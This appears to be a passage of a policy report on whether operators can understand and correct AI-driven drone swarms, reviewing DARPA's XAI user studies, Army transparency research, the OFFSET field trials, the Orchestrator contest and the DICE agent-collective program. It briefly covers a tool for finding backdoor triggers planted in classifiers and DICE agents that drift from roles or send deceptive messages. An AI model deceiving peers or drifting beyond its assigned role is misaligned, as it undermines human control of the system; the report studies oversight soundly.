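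DARPA gave the teams two kinds of problem. In data analysis, software searches a huge collection of video and other material and sends recommendations to an intelligence analyst, who must discard the false alarms. In autonomy, an operator sends a machine, trained by reinforcement learning, on a series of simulated missions. The operator receives explanations of the machine's behaviour in an after-action review, then decides which future tasks to give it.

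The operator of the search drones in the flooded valley would therefore have received the explanation after the mission. It might have persuaded the operator not to send the drones into another flooded valley, but it would have come too late to help anyone stranded in the west. Gunning's call also described a single simulated agent, such as one drone. A separate DARPA program, OFFSET, covered swarms.

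### Correction as "extra credit"

Gunning hedged from the start on the sixth question, "How do I correct an error?" His slides list four things an explanation should do for the user, and the last is to "convey how to correct the system's mistakes (perhaps)". Another slide pairs each of the six questions with what the user could say once the program succeeded. "Why did you do that?" is paired with "I understand why", but the sixth question is paired with "I know why you erred", which does not mention correction. Gunning's November 2017 progress update, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, kept the same pairing.

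These are different achievements, since a user can know why a system erred and still have no way to correct it.

The evaluation plan had the same priorities. It proposed measuring:

- satisfaction, from users' ratings of how clear and useful an explanation was;
- the user's mental model, meaning their understanding of how the system works, tested partly by asking them to predict what it would do;
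- task performance, meaning whether explanations improved the user's own decisions;
- trust, meaning whether users knew when to rely on the system;
- correctability, meaning whether users could identify and correct errors, which the plan labelled "extra credit".

The mental-model tests could include a question about how to intervene, but a user can answer that without intervening. By 2019, the table of measures that Gunning and Aha published no longer included correction, although a diagram in the same article still listed it as extra credit. The experiments were to compare a system with full explanations, the same system with partial explanations or none, and a conventional system that could not produce explanations. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of an explanation, but it does not test the effect of letting users change the system.

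A few teams worked on correction. The University of Texas at Dallas designed an interface that let users correct the underlying model and add background knowledge. The Palo Alto Research Center planned a module that would let test pilots refine and train a simulated drone. The common measures did not require such features.

### What 12,700 participants showed

Matt Turek of DARPA summarised the program's results in a July 2021 briefing, *Explainable AI (XAI)*. He counted 12,700 participants in its user studies. About 10,800 worked through an experiment unsupervised, for example on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Researchers guided the other 1,900 in person or by video call.

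Users preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that only gave decisions. But explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need help, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong, and particularly valuable in unusual cases. This last finding is the most encouraging for swarm supervision, because unusual cases are the ones in which an operator has to step in. Turek cited a May 2019 evaluation report for these findings, two years before the program ended, so they may not reflect its later experiments.

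One of Turek's examples shows how a user can predict a machine's answers and still miss its mistakes. Rutgers University and GE Healthcare built a system that looks for a collapsed lung in medical images and explains its decision by showing similar images. In a user study, radiologists could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict whether the patient had the condition. This is a success if the aim is to understand the algorithm, but a radiologist who correctly predicts a wrong answer without knowing it is wrong will not correct it.

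Another project came closer to testing error detection. Carnegie Mellon University built a tool to help people find hidden triggers, which an attacker can plant in an image classifier to make it give wrong answers. As of September 2020, a person using the tool did better than the automated detectors alone. These users did not have to keep a vehicle safe while they inspected the classifier.

The finding closest to correction came from the University of California, Berkeley, where researchers let people advise a self-driving car through written rules. Turek reported that this improved safety and that it raised users' trust significantly more than explanations alone. He called an advisable system the counterpart of an explainable one, because it takes in explanations and changes its behaviour. For the search drones, a rule might be "a team walking towards a bridge may be about to cross it".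 An operator who thought of the rule before launch could have prevented the error. Finding and replacing the false value after the drones have misread the foot team requires a different skill.

Turek did not break down the 12,700 participants by what the studies measured, so his figures don't show what share of them tried to correct a system. His list of main findings does not include how often users corrected an error, how long they took or how often they made matters worse.

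### Four ways to explain a tank

Six of the DARPA teams worked on autonomy. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) first reported an unusually detailed experiment by the team at Oregon State University. The team built a simple strategy game in which an AI-controlled tank, surrounded by four quadrants, must attack an object in one of them every turn. The tank gains points for damaging enemies and loses points when it or its friends are damaged.

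The 124 participants had never taken an AI course, though most had played strategy games. Each followed the same 14 decisions in a two-hour session. They predicted which object the tank would attack, then saw what it did, along with whatever explanation their group received. At the end, they described how the tank made its decisions.

One group saw no explanation, a second saw saliency maps, a third saw reward bars, and a fourth saw both. Saliency maps highlight the parts of the input that most affect the AI's estimates. To produce them, the researchers changed one feature at a time, for instance by turning a friend into an enemy, and measured how much the AI's predicted score changed.

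Reward bars break the predicted score into parts. For each possible action *a* in a situation *s*, the AI estimates the total future reward *Q*(*s*, *a*) and picks the action with the highest total. The researchers trained it to estimate six kinds of reward separately, such as the points for destroying an enemy fort or the penalty for damaging a friendly one, so that

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*₁(*s*, *a*) + *Q*₂(*s*, *a*) + … + *Q*₆(*s*, *a*).

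Each bar shows one of the six terms. The AI adds these terms and chooses the largest sum, so the bars show the numbers that determined its choice rather than an explanation produced afterwards.

The group with both explanations described the tank's reasoning significantly better than the group with none (*p* = 0.005). The reward bars also revealed a fault in the AI, which predicted large penalties for hitting its friends even when it was attacking enemies. During training it had sometimes fired at random to explore the game, and its estimates still included the friends it had hit that way. Only eight of the 124 participants noticed the fault, and all eight had seen reward bars. Seeing the bars therefore seems to have been necessary for noticing it, but far from sufficient.

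### Why no explanation won

The results for prediction were much less consistent. On four of the 14 decisions, at least 75 percent of the people who saw no explanation predicted correctly, so explanations had little room to help. On two others, where the tank attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than the 25 percent expected from guessing. On one of these two, everyone who saw only reward bars predicted incorrectly. The tank's own health was probably decisive there, and the bars didn't show how much weight the AI gave it.

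On three decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with none did best. On one of these, a participant without explanations correctly predicted that the tank would attack the enemy with the lowest health. A participant with both explanations tried to combine the tank's own health, the difference between friends and enemies, and a supposed preference for healthier targets, and chose the wrong quadrant. No group improved during the session.

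At every decision, people with both explanations also took longer than the time for the game alone plus the extra time that each explanation added on its own. They ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined, although they had 12 minutes for the first decision and eight for each of the rest. The comparison is slightly unfair to them, because they could consult four rows of saliency maps while the saliency group had one.

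*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) also reported participants' ratings of their own workload. The reward bars had helped eight people find the fault, but participants who saw the bars reported significantly higher mental demand than those who saw only saliency maps. Anderson and colleagues suggested giving explanations on demand, so that users who don't need one can ignore it. This would reduce the burden, but operators would have to suspect that something is wrong before asking for an explanation, and six drones searching in good order may not arouse suspicion.

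The game had one tank, four options and generous time limits. A swarm operator has more machines and less time, so the demand on attention is likely to be greater. Trained operators might cope better than students who had just learned the game, but the experiment can't show how much better.

### Hunting for faults after the game

In *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues on the Oregon State team suspected that people had struggled to form a coherent picture of the tank's reasoning because the reasoning itself was not coherent. They then built a new AI that plays a version of the game StarCraft 2 and predicts the consequences of its possible moves before choosing one. Its explanation shows part of this search as a branching diagram. In a study with 22 participants, those who saw the predictions made nine reports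 of flaws based on the explanations, compared with four from those who did not.

The researchers also noticed that participants had to invent their own method for using the explanations. To give them one, the researchers borrowed the Army's after-action review, in which soldiers go through what was supposed to happen, what did happen and why. *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) tested this method on 65 experienced players of strategy games with no background in AI. All of them saw the same explanations, and 33 also followed the review process.

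Participants looked for ten faults across two decisions. In one of the faults, the AI predicted that its opponent would have two soldiers of a type when the opponent owned a single building that could produce only one per round. Those who followed the process found 23 percent of the faults on average, and the others found 8 percent. Precision, the share of reported problems that were real faults, was 18 percent with the process and 12 percent without it.

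The improvement is large, and an instruction sheet takes little work compared with a new control policy. But even the better group missed more than three quarters of the faults, under conditions that made them easier to find. The researchers had exaggerated the faults that were hard to notice and allowed 10 to 40 minutes for each decision. They had also told all participants that the AI would lose and that their job was to find problems, whereas an operator in the field doesn't know in advance whether there is a fault.

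The low precision could be an even bigger problem for correction. If an operator overwrote a value every time something looked wrong, and was right about as often as these participants, most of the overwritten values would have been correct. This could not happen in the experiment, because participants described what they would change about the AI's decisions but could not change them. Khanna and colleagues point out that locating a fault is necessary for repairing it but may not be enough.

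### The Army's three levels of transparency

The Army Research Laboratory approached the problem from the operator's side. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, adapted an established account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together and projects what will happen next. Their model sorts what an interface should tell the operator about an AI agent into three levels:

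1. What the agent is doing: its current state, goals and proposed actions.
2. Why it is doing it: its reasoning and the constraints it takes into account.
3. What it expects to happen: the predicted outcome, the chance of success and the uncertainty.

For a search drone in the valley, level 1 would be "turning east to search sector 5". Level 2 would add "because the foot team is moving west". Level 3 might be "both sides of the valley covered in 40 minutes, assuming the foot team stays in the west". The false belief first appears at level 2, and level 3 shows that the coverage forecast depends on it. Chen and colleagues note that an operator short of time may need only levels 1 and 3. That would be risky here if the forecast left out its assumption, because the operator would see an unqualified prediction of full coverage and no sign of the error.

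Unlike DARPA's autonomy problem, the Army model is meant to help the operator decide whether to intervene during the mission. Chen and colleagues classify the results of that decision by whether the machine was right and what the operator did. They classify responses to an agent's suggestions, but the same categories apply just as well to a drone's estimate of where the foot team is going.

| The drones' estimate | What the operator does | Result in the Army's terms |
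| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | Leaves it alone | Proper use |
| Correct | Changes it | Disuse |
| Wrong | Leaves it alone | Misuse |
| Wrong | Replaces it with the true value | Proper disuse |
| Wrong | Replaces it with another wrong value | Error |

In the last two rows, both operators rightly distrust the estimate, but one changes it to "moving east" and the other to "standing still". A test of correction has to count these cases separately. An experiment that measures only whether people trust the machine at the right times can't distinguish them.

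The three levels cover only the information the agent gives the operator. The 2014 report also cites "directability", which includes letting operators modify the agent's assumptions, as a characteristic of transparent automation. Modifying an assumption is very close to correcting a belief, but directability is not one of the levels, so a display could provide all three without accepting any input.

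### An operator with several vehicles

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), the laboratory's researchers and their colleagues tested the model in a simulation where one person managed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an AI agent recommended a first-choice plan and a backup. Every participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight missions the first choice was wrong, because the agent lacked outside information such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report. A participant who always accepted the first choice would therefore have been right in 15 of the 24 missions.

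Performance and trust rose with transparency, while workload and response time did not. This is a better result than Oregon State's, and the task probably explains part of the difference. Participants compared two finished plans using information the agent lacked, and did not have to work out how the agent made decisions in general.

The experiment gives evidence that people can use explanations to reject bad advice. However, the agent had already prepared an alternative plan, so a participant who rejected the first one didn't have to identify a false belief, supply the true value or anticipate how several robots would respond. The vehicles also waited for approval, whereas a swarm keeps moving while its operator decides.

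Chen, Barnes and colleagues reviewed the laboratory's simulations in 2017 and reported that performance consistently improved as agents became more transparent. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), from the same laboratory, complicates this finding. It studied complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that is usually right. Participants guided a convoy of three vehicles with help from a route-planning agent whose suggestions were right about two thirds of the time. Seeing some of the agent's reasoning made people less likely to accept a bad route, but they became complacent again when the researchers added more detail that was harder to interpret.

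### When explanations increase reliance

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues ran a controlled experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with the help of a language model. Adding an explanation made people rely more on the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself.

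This result is compatible with DARPA's finding that explanations help most when the AI is wrong, despite the apparent conflict, if the benefit depends on what the user can check. Participants in the Army's vehicle simulation had information that the agent lacked, so they could check its reasoning against that information. Someone who doesn't know the answer to a factual question can rely only on the explanation, and a fluent explanation is persuasive. A source gives that person something else to consult.

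An operator who reads "foot team moving west" and has no other view of the foot team is in the second position. The explanation might make the operator more confident in the false belief. If the display puts the latest camera image next to the estimate, the operator could notice the bridge. Chatbot users under no time pressure are an imperfect guide to military operators, but the mechanism is plausible for both. A developer could test it by showing operators wrong estimates with and without the image.

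MIT Lincoln Laboratory reported that a study by its own researchers found that scientists often don't test explainable AI methods on people at all. DARPA's program was unusually careful by that standard, though it mostly left out correction.

### From explanations to military values

The second half of Turek's 2021 briefing covered a different problem, how to evaluate a decision when there is no right answer. Someone treating casualties with too few supplies may have only bad options, and experts will disagree about them. Turek proposed giving the same scenarios to a group of trusted human decision-makers and to the system under test, then measuring how closely the system's choices match the distribution of the humans' choices. DARPA pursued this idea in its In the Moment program, which began in 2022 and focused on medical triage.

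A later program, Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams, uses simulated human teammates to study how people and AI work together. This could reduce the need to recruit thousands of participants. But a simulated operator overlooks only the errors its designers have made it overlook, so researchers need to check the method against real operators before relying on it to study problems like complacency.

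DARPA started the Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) program in 2024. Its contractors are developing benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. The program does not build weapons. XAI focused on whether a person understood and appropriately trusted the system, while ASIMOV is an attempt to measure more directly whether the system is suitable for a situation. Both programs are based on the assumption that a general principle is of little use to a tester until someone turns it into a measurement.

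A good score on such a benchmark would give a reviewer evidence about the choices a swarm makes in the scenarios tested, but less evidence about choices that rest on a false belief. When the six drones all went east, they were trying to search the side of the valley that nobody else was covering, as a conscientious rescuer would.

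## What swarm programs ask of the operator and what field trials showed

DARPA's OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) program put one person in charge of a large group of real robots, which the agency's explainable AI experiments never did. OFFSET began in 2017 and held its last field exercise in November 2021. In 2026 the Pentagon launched Orchestrator, a contest for software that turns spoken orders into instructions for a swarm, and DARPA announced DICE, a program on collectives of up to 100,000 AI agents. From one program to the next, the operator gives broader orders and software fills in more of the detail.

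### OFFSET and command by plays

Two teams built swarms for OFFSET. One, led by the defense contractor Raytheon BBN, studied its own operators, whom it called swarm commanders. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reported the results. The team's small, cheap drones and ground rovers searched a mock town at an Army training site for clues to the location of a high-value target, then tried to secure the target.

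The commander directed the swarm with "tactics", prepared group behaviours that work like plays in American football. To inspect a building, the commander pointed at it in a virtual-reality model of the town and picked "Surveil". A central program called the dispatcher found nearby drones with suitable cameras, and each drone planned its own route. The commander could adjust the tactic by drawing a different search area or naming the drones to use. Before a mission, the team bundled many tactics into a mission plan and rehearsed it in simulation. The plan ran in stages, and the commander released each stage with a virtual button.

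The commander could not see the robots directly, but could point at one in the model to check its type, equipment, battery level, current task and planned route, and whether its data was up to date. Spoken alerts announced failures, such as "Surveil failed". This information is mostly level 1 of the Army's three levels of transparency, which covers what the robot is doing. The displays that Adams and colleagues describe did not include level 2, the robot's reasons.

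The commander could stop a robot, send it home, nudge it out of a traffic jam, give it a new task or end a tactic for a whole group. In the flooded valley, these controls would have let the operator send drone 4 west or draw a box around the west side, but not change "moving west" to "moving east". One commander said the interface had no real way to amend the mission plan when new intelligence came in, so the commanders issued new tactics alongside it.

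The exercise also made it unusually easy for the robots to recognise people and objects. DARPA represented gunmen, civilians, bombs and clues with AprilTags, printed square codes similar to QR codes, so that the teams could concentrate on making the swarms larger. A drone that read a tag looked up its number in a table, so it was unlikely to mistake a civilian for a gunman, though it could miss a tag. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that recognising real objects would produce more errors, and that displaying the software's confidence in each identification might add to the commander's workload.

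They had tried live video in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors, because the images were poor, bandwidth was scarce and robots often lost contact. Inside buildings, the robots had no link at all. In the valley, raw video was one of the few ways the operator could discover that the foot team had crossed the bridge. The commander of a hundred robots may have no such independent evidence.

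### The workload results

The last exercise took place at Fort Campbell from 3 to 19 November 2021. The team ran 20 shifts and collected data on its commanders in 12 of them. Four of the 12 used only simulated robots because rain had forced the team to move to a hotel conference room. Both commanders had helped develop the system.

Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can supervise a swarm of a hundred robots, but some of the robots in their trials were simulated. In the main shifts, from 14 to 17 November, the swarm had between 81 and 93 physical robots and between 30 and 125 simulated ones. On 16 November, one commander deployed 74 different physical robots in the first 35 minutes, and went on to deploy 103 different robots after the team added 30 simulated ones. Simulated robots are easier to command because they never block each other and always carry out their tasks. The team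 put its largest physical swarm, 140 robots, in the launch area on 18 November, when the two commanders shared the work.

To estimate workload, the researchers fitted the commanders with a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and with a microphone. A meter on the table measured noise. Neural networks converted these signals into estimates of four components of workload: cognitive, physical, auditory and speech. The fifth component, visual workload, requires an eye tracker, which did not fit under the headset, so the researchers took an average value from an existing model of a person supervising a single aircraft. Every five seconds, they combined the components into a score *W* between 0 and 100:

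*W* = 100 × (*R* + *M*) / 70.4

Here *R* is the estimate from the components they measured, *M* is the average value for any they did not measure, and 70.4 is the highest value in the reference model. A score of 60 or more counted as overload, and 25 or less as underload.

The visual part of *M* is a fixed average, so a moment of intense visual strain could not raise the score. One commander attributed 35 percent of the workload to vision, more than to anything else. The noise meter produced usable data in five shifts, but only 22 percent of its readings in those shifts were good, and the researchers filled the gaps with random values drawn around the average. Stress inflated the physical component by raising heart and breathing rates.

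Of 12,181 usable scores, 377 (about 3 percent) showed overload. Each score covered five seconds, so overload lasted 31 minutes in total. It occurred in eight of the 12 shifts, and no shift showed underload. The most severe episodes all came from two shifts with the same commander.

| Episode | Severity | What the commander was doing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 November, 10:07 | Highest score, 70.2 | Working out which robots were still blocked, and whether returning ones had finished or been put out of action |
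| 16 November, 10:23 | 2 min 10 s | Giving tasks to larger groups, which caused more blockages |
| 16 November, 10:43 | 3 min 35 s | Working out how many robots were still active and how many needed new batteries |
| 17 November, 12:44 | 4 min 15 s | Trying to issue tactics while the communications network kept failing |

The number of robots does not explain this pattern well. The longest episode came when the commander had 30 robots, all simulated. In two of the other episodes, the commander was trying to find out what had happened to the swarm. Distinguished visitors were also watching on the morning of 16 November, and the commander rated stress near the maximum, so the audience caused some of the strain that day.

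Choosing individual robots was another burden. The dispatcher assigned both real and simulated drones, but on one shift the team told a commander to launch only simulated ones from the staging area, where a mistake could have endangered the safety crew. That commander reported feeling "red lined" whenever the automatic assignment was unreliable. A commander also said that picking robots one by one was tedious and error-prone and left no attention for higher-level tasks. Reassigning one drone by hand is manageable in a swarm of six, but an operator who must reassign 40 out of a hundred is back to controlling drones individually.

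### Why a manageable workload is not understanding

The study's measures were the workload scores and the commanders' own ratings of their workload, stress and fatigue. The researchers did not test whether the commanders could predict what a group of drones would do next or explain why it had done something. They also did not plant a false belief in the swarm to see whether a commander would notice.

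A low workload score can mean that the operator understands the swarm well or that the operator has noticed nothing wrong. In the valley, six drones search the east in good order while their operator watches calmly, and the score stays normal. It would rise if the operator noticed that the west had no drones and began to investigate. On 16 November, the commander's highest score came during this kind of effort.

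The score also does not measure whether a correction is possible. On 17 November, in gusts of up to 28 miles per hour, the commander launched the mission plan at 13:31 while the display was receiving no data from the robots. Drones of an older model began falling almost immediately. Team members asked the commander to recall that model, but the commander could not issue orders until the data returned. The commander began sending the recall at 13:37. For about six minutes, the commander knew what to do but could not do it, yet only 6 percent of the scores from that shift indicated overload.

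The other commander described a subtler failure. Data from the robots arrived at least half a minute late, but the team kept assigning tasks anyway. "We were flying blind," the commander said. A drone moving at 10 metres a second would have been 300 metres from where the display showed it.

The OFFSET result is still useful, because an overloaded operator is unlikely to correct anything. The researchers obtained it in cold, windy weather, on days that averaged 13.5 hours at the site, with equipment that kept breaking. Few laboratory studies come close to these conditions. But both commanders had worked on the project since 2017 and typically used the interface for several hours a week, so their performance is closer to an upper limit than to what an ordinary soldier would achieve.

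### Orchestrator and the plain-language order

Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* reports that the Navy demonstrated group control of drones and boats more than a decade ago, but with about a dozen boats making very simple manoeuvres, or drones following choreographed routines. The Pentagon now wants one person to direct mixed groups of machines from different manufacturers. On 13 January 2026, its Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which works with commercial technology companies, launched the Orchestrator contest with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. DIU (2026) offered up to $100 million for software that converts a commander's speech, text or touch into instructions for the machines.

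Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) quotes two sample orders from the guidance for companies. One places five craft "in echelon left", a diagonal formation. This is a play in the OFFSET sense, and anyone looking at a map can see whether the craft are in formation. The other tells the craft to hold position and save their batteries unless a threat crosses a line on the map, so the software has to determine what counts as a threat. If it mistakes a fishing boat crossing the line for a patrol boat, the craft will leave their positions even though the software interpreted the order correctly.

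The operator therefore has to catch two kinds of mistake. The software can misinterpret the order, or it can interpret the order correctly but act on a mistaken assessment of the situation. Having the software repeat the order back in plain words would expose many mistakes of interpretation. It would not have helped in the valley, where the drones followed their search rule but misread the foot team.

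Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, said at the launch that the human must always have "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why". The words "and why" go further than Directive 3000.09, which requires feedback on system status. But his remark in a news release does not bind contractors. A reviewer would have to find the same requirement in the contest guidance or a later contract, along with the Pentagon's test for whether a company had met it.

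The guidance itself is firmer about communications. It warns that jamming or terrain may cut the link, and requires a realistic display of communications availability and autonomous behaviour, "preventing false assumptions of control". The OFFSET commanders knew their picture was out of date. An operator who does not know this may send a correction, see the drone's icon turn on the screen and assume the drone has turned too. For the search drones, a realistic display might show that drone 4 last made contact 90 seconds ago and will keep searching the east until the link returns.

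The guidance also requires the software to work when the connection is intermittent. This is sensible, since a swarm that froze whenever it lost contact would be easy to defeat. But while the connection is down, the machines keep acting on their last assessment of the situation, and the operator cannot correct them.

According to Breaking Defense, the contest is also meant to let an ordinary service member command the machines without special training. That fits poorly with the directive, which relies on training to teach operators most of what they must understand about a weapon's capabilities and limitations. An operator needs little training to speak an order but still has to know when the swarm is likely to misread a situation, such as a valley with flooded roads. An interface that anyone can use might put more people without that knowledge in charge of swarms.

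DIU planned a series of increasingly difficult "sprints" over about six months and would drop companies that failed to complete one. According to people quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026), OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' speech into digital instructions and would not help operate the swarm or choose targets. This division of labour makes it harder to tell an operator why a drone turned, because the component that translates the order would have to get the reasons from another company's software. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reported that Google withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review, although its submission had been successful.

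The list of entrants does not show how well operators understood the prototypes. A reviewer assessing a product from this contest should ask for its sprint results. The reviewer should also ask whether any sprint included a swarm that was wrong about something, because completing a sprint could mean only that the machines did what the operator said.

The Pentagon released video of a related experiment, Swarm Forge, the day after the contest opened. In the test on 8 January, one lead drone and three expendable attack drones hit three simulated tanks within seconds. The video's narrator says the lead drone "will identify what needs to be hit". Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI. Both accounts can be true if the lead drone only recognised tanks that the operator had already chosen.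 If the drone chose the targets itself, the directive would class the system as autonomous. In either case, if the lead drone misidentified a target, it could send all three attack drones to the wrong place, and anyone trying to intervene would have only seconds.

### DICE and control by software

DARPA published the call for proposals for its Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE) program on 10 June 2026. The program's agents are software built on models such as large language models, and they will operate only in simulation. One simulated drone might contain separate agents for navigation, perception and networking, while other agents could run a factory or negotiate for raw materials. A collective of 100,000 agents is therefore not a swarm of 100,000 drones, though the call lists commanding a swarm as one possible use.

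The plan in the Information Processing Techniques Office's *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)* (2026) has three phases over 36 months:

| Phase | Length | Agents | Messages between agents | Main aim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 months | 500 | 5,000 | Outperform a centrally directed system |
| 2 | 15 months | 5,000 | 50,000 | Withstand hostile or compromised agents |
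| 3 | 12 months | 100,000 | 1 million | Scale up |

The user gives a mission to whichever agents are within reach, which pass it on. The agents divide the work among themselves, with no central planner. Software attached to each agent coordinates it with its neighbours and keeps it in its assigned role. DARPA wants useful group behaviour to emerge from these interactions while staying predictable, consistent with military doctrine and faithful to the user's intent. In the last phase, agents will also create other agents, so the user may not know how many there are.

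DARPA favours this design because it considers central control too slow for combat and says it gives an enemy a single point to attack. OFFSET's robots, for example, received their tasks through one dispatcher and one network, and when the network failed, the commander could do almost nothing. A collective that reorganises itself after losing members would cope better. DARPA also intends the collective to remain under human control, but whether it would depends on what the program measures.

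The metrics section covers scalability, adaptability and resilience. Scalability is the complexity of the missions the collective can complete, measured by the number of agents, roles and messages. Adaptability is the number of messages the agents need to recover from a disruption. In the first phase, this number may grow with the square of the number of agents, which would mean about 10 billion messages for 100,000 agents. By the last phase, it should grow only in proportion to the number of agents. Resilience is the number of reasoning steps an agent can take before it drifts out of its role.

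None of these metrics measures whether a person understands the collective or can correct it, so a collective could do well in every phase even if its user could do neither. DARPA also does not expect research on human subjects, and bidders who want to include it must first explain why they need it. DARPA describes the metrics as notional and expects the team that runs the tests to refine them, so DARPA could still add a measure of human control.

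One proposed measure of drift shows how much this omission matters. It divides an agent's error into systematic bias, meaning how far off the agent is on average, and variance, meaning how much its answers scatter:

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose an agent always places the foot team 3 kilometres too far west. Its squared bias is 9 and its variance is 0, so its incoherence is 0, the best possible score. Another agent is right on average, but its estimates scatter around the true position with a variance of 1. Its incoherence is 1, the worst possible score, although its total error is a ninth of the first agent's.

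DARPA chose this ratio to separate unreliability from consistent error, and expects to measure mission success as well. An agent that misplaced a rescue team would probably lower mission success, but that can be measured only after the mission. An alarm based on this ratio would not have gone off in the valley, because all six drones made the same mistake every time.

DARPA's demand that agents resist deception creates a harder problem. Agents must cope with false messages from compromised members and learn which members to isolate. Suppose the user correctly tells one agent that the foot team has turned east, while thousands of other agents agree that it is still in the west. The swarm may be unable to tell this single dissenting report from an attack. DARPA asks bidders how agents should handle deceptive messages from their peers, but not how they should recognise a genuine correction from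 the user. Giving the user's messages special authority would solve this, but it would also make those messages very valuable for an enemy to forge.

The competition could also discourage teams from building agents that consult the user. In the second and third phases, DICE teams play against each other, and DARPA will use playoff results to decide which teams continue. A team whose agents pause to ask for guidance may lose to one whose agents do not, unless the scoring rewards asking.

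### Who corrects the swarm

All of the programs combine human correction with limits set in advance and correction by software, in very different proportions.

| Program | Operator during the mission | Limits set beforehand | Software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OFFSET | Stops, recalls or reassigns robots and issues new tactics | A rehearsed mission plan, released in stages | Robots find ways around blockages and swap places when batteries run low |
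| Orchestrator | Gives new orders in plain language while the link works | Conditions in the order, such as a line on the map | Adapts the plan to new information without asking |
| DICE | Sets the mission | Roles, doctrine and constraints on the agents | Detects drifting agents, isolates faulty ones and reassigns their work |

An OFFSET commander who noticed the empty west side of the valley could have sent drones there in a minute or two, if the network was working. An Orchestrator operator could give the same order by voice, but in either case the order would not correct the drones' false belief.

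Speech would also be a natural way to correct a swarm's beliefs. An operator could say, "The foot team has crossed the bridge and is going up the east side." That sentence states a fact, but both of the sample orders that Breaking Defense quotes are commands, and software built to turn commands into movements might have no way to record a fact. The contest would come much closer to letting operators correct a swarm's beliefs if it required entries to accept facts, pass them to every machine and show which machines had received them.

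Limits set beforehand are more dependable when communications fail, because they are stored on the robots. A drone can obey an instruction to stay inside the valley without further contact. But all six drones would have obeyed that instruction even while leaving the west unsearched.

Software can correct a swarm faster than any person can, and it is the only way to do so when the enemy is jamming the link. That is a good reason to want what DICE is trying to build. But software can only repair faults it can detect, such as a silent drone, a contradiction between agents or a departure from an assigned role. If software handles those, the operator is left to catch the false beliefs that every robot shares. That takes more understanding, and the operator will have had less practice at intervening.

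### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new military command for drones and robots on 30 September 2026. The command is meant to both buy and use these systems, so that operators and companies can adapt them in fast cycles (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Owen West, who took leave from directing the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), leads the team preparing the command, known as Project Agincourt.

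A Pentagon memo of 30 November sets deadlines for the Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon plans to discuss the command's legal powers with Congress by 31 December, send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command initially operational by 1 October 2027. A new command of this kind needs legislation, but according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act in time.

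DARPA told bidders to budget for DICE to start in February 2027. On that schedule, the first formal evaluation of its 500-agent collectives would take place that September, weeks before the command is due to open, and the final 100,000-agent competition would follow in December 2029. The command will therefore have to field its first swarms with technology closer to that of OFFSET and Orchestrator, in which an operator still gives orders during the mission.

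The approved mission statement, as Vincent quotes it, calls for building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" quickly and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy equipment with cheap drones. It does not mention human judgment or the operator's ability to correct a swarm. Directive 3000.09 still applies, but a command that judges itself by cost and speed will have little reason of its own to pay for trials in which a swarm is deliberately made to err.

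Its plans for personnel are more promising. The memo gave Project Agincourt until 4 December to direct the armed services on career fields for robotics, and Hegseth wants lasting expertise and career paths for what he called autonomous warfighters. Specialists who spend years with swarms could learn where a control policy tends to fail, as the OFFSET commanders evidently did with theirs. The Orchestrator contest, however, is for software that lets someone without that experience command a swarm.

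## Writing the requirement so that it can be tested

To be testable, a contract has to specify what testers will do to the swarm, what the operator must then achieve, how quickly and how often. A buyer such as the Autonomous Warfare Command could instead copy the wording of Directive 3000.09 and ask for an interface that is "readily understandable to trained operators" and gives "transparent feedback on system status". Every company would promise both, and no test could show that a company had failed to deliver them.

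The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often "subjective, untestable, or poorly defined". It gives the example of a robot arm that must avoid objects while picking up a tool. Engineers may write contradictory requirements that the arm shall not contact objects and that it shall grasp the tool, which is itself an object. Or they may delete everything about autonomy except the broadest goal because they consider it untestable. The guidebook also acknowledges that there are still no established standards for testing against the department's AI ethical principles, more than two years after the directive told officials to write some.

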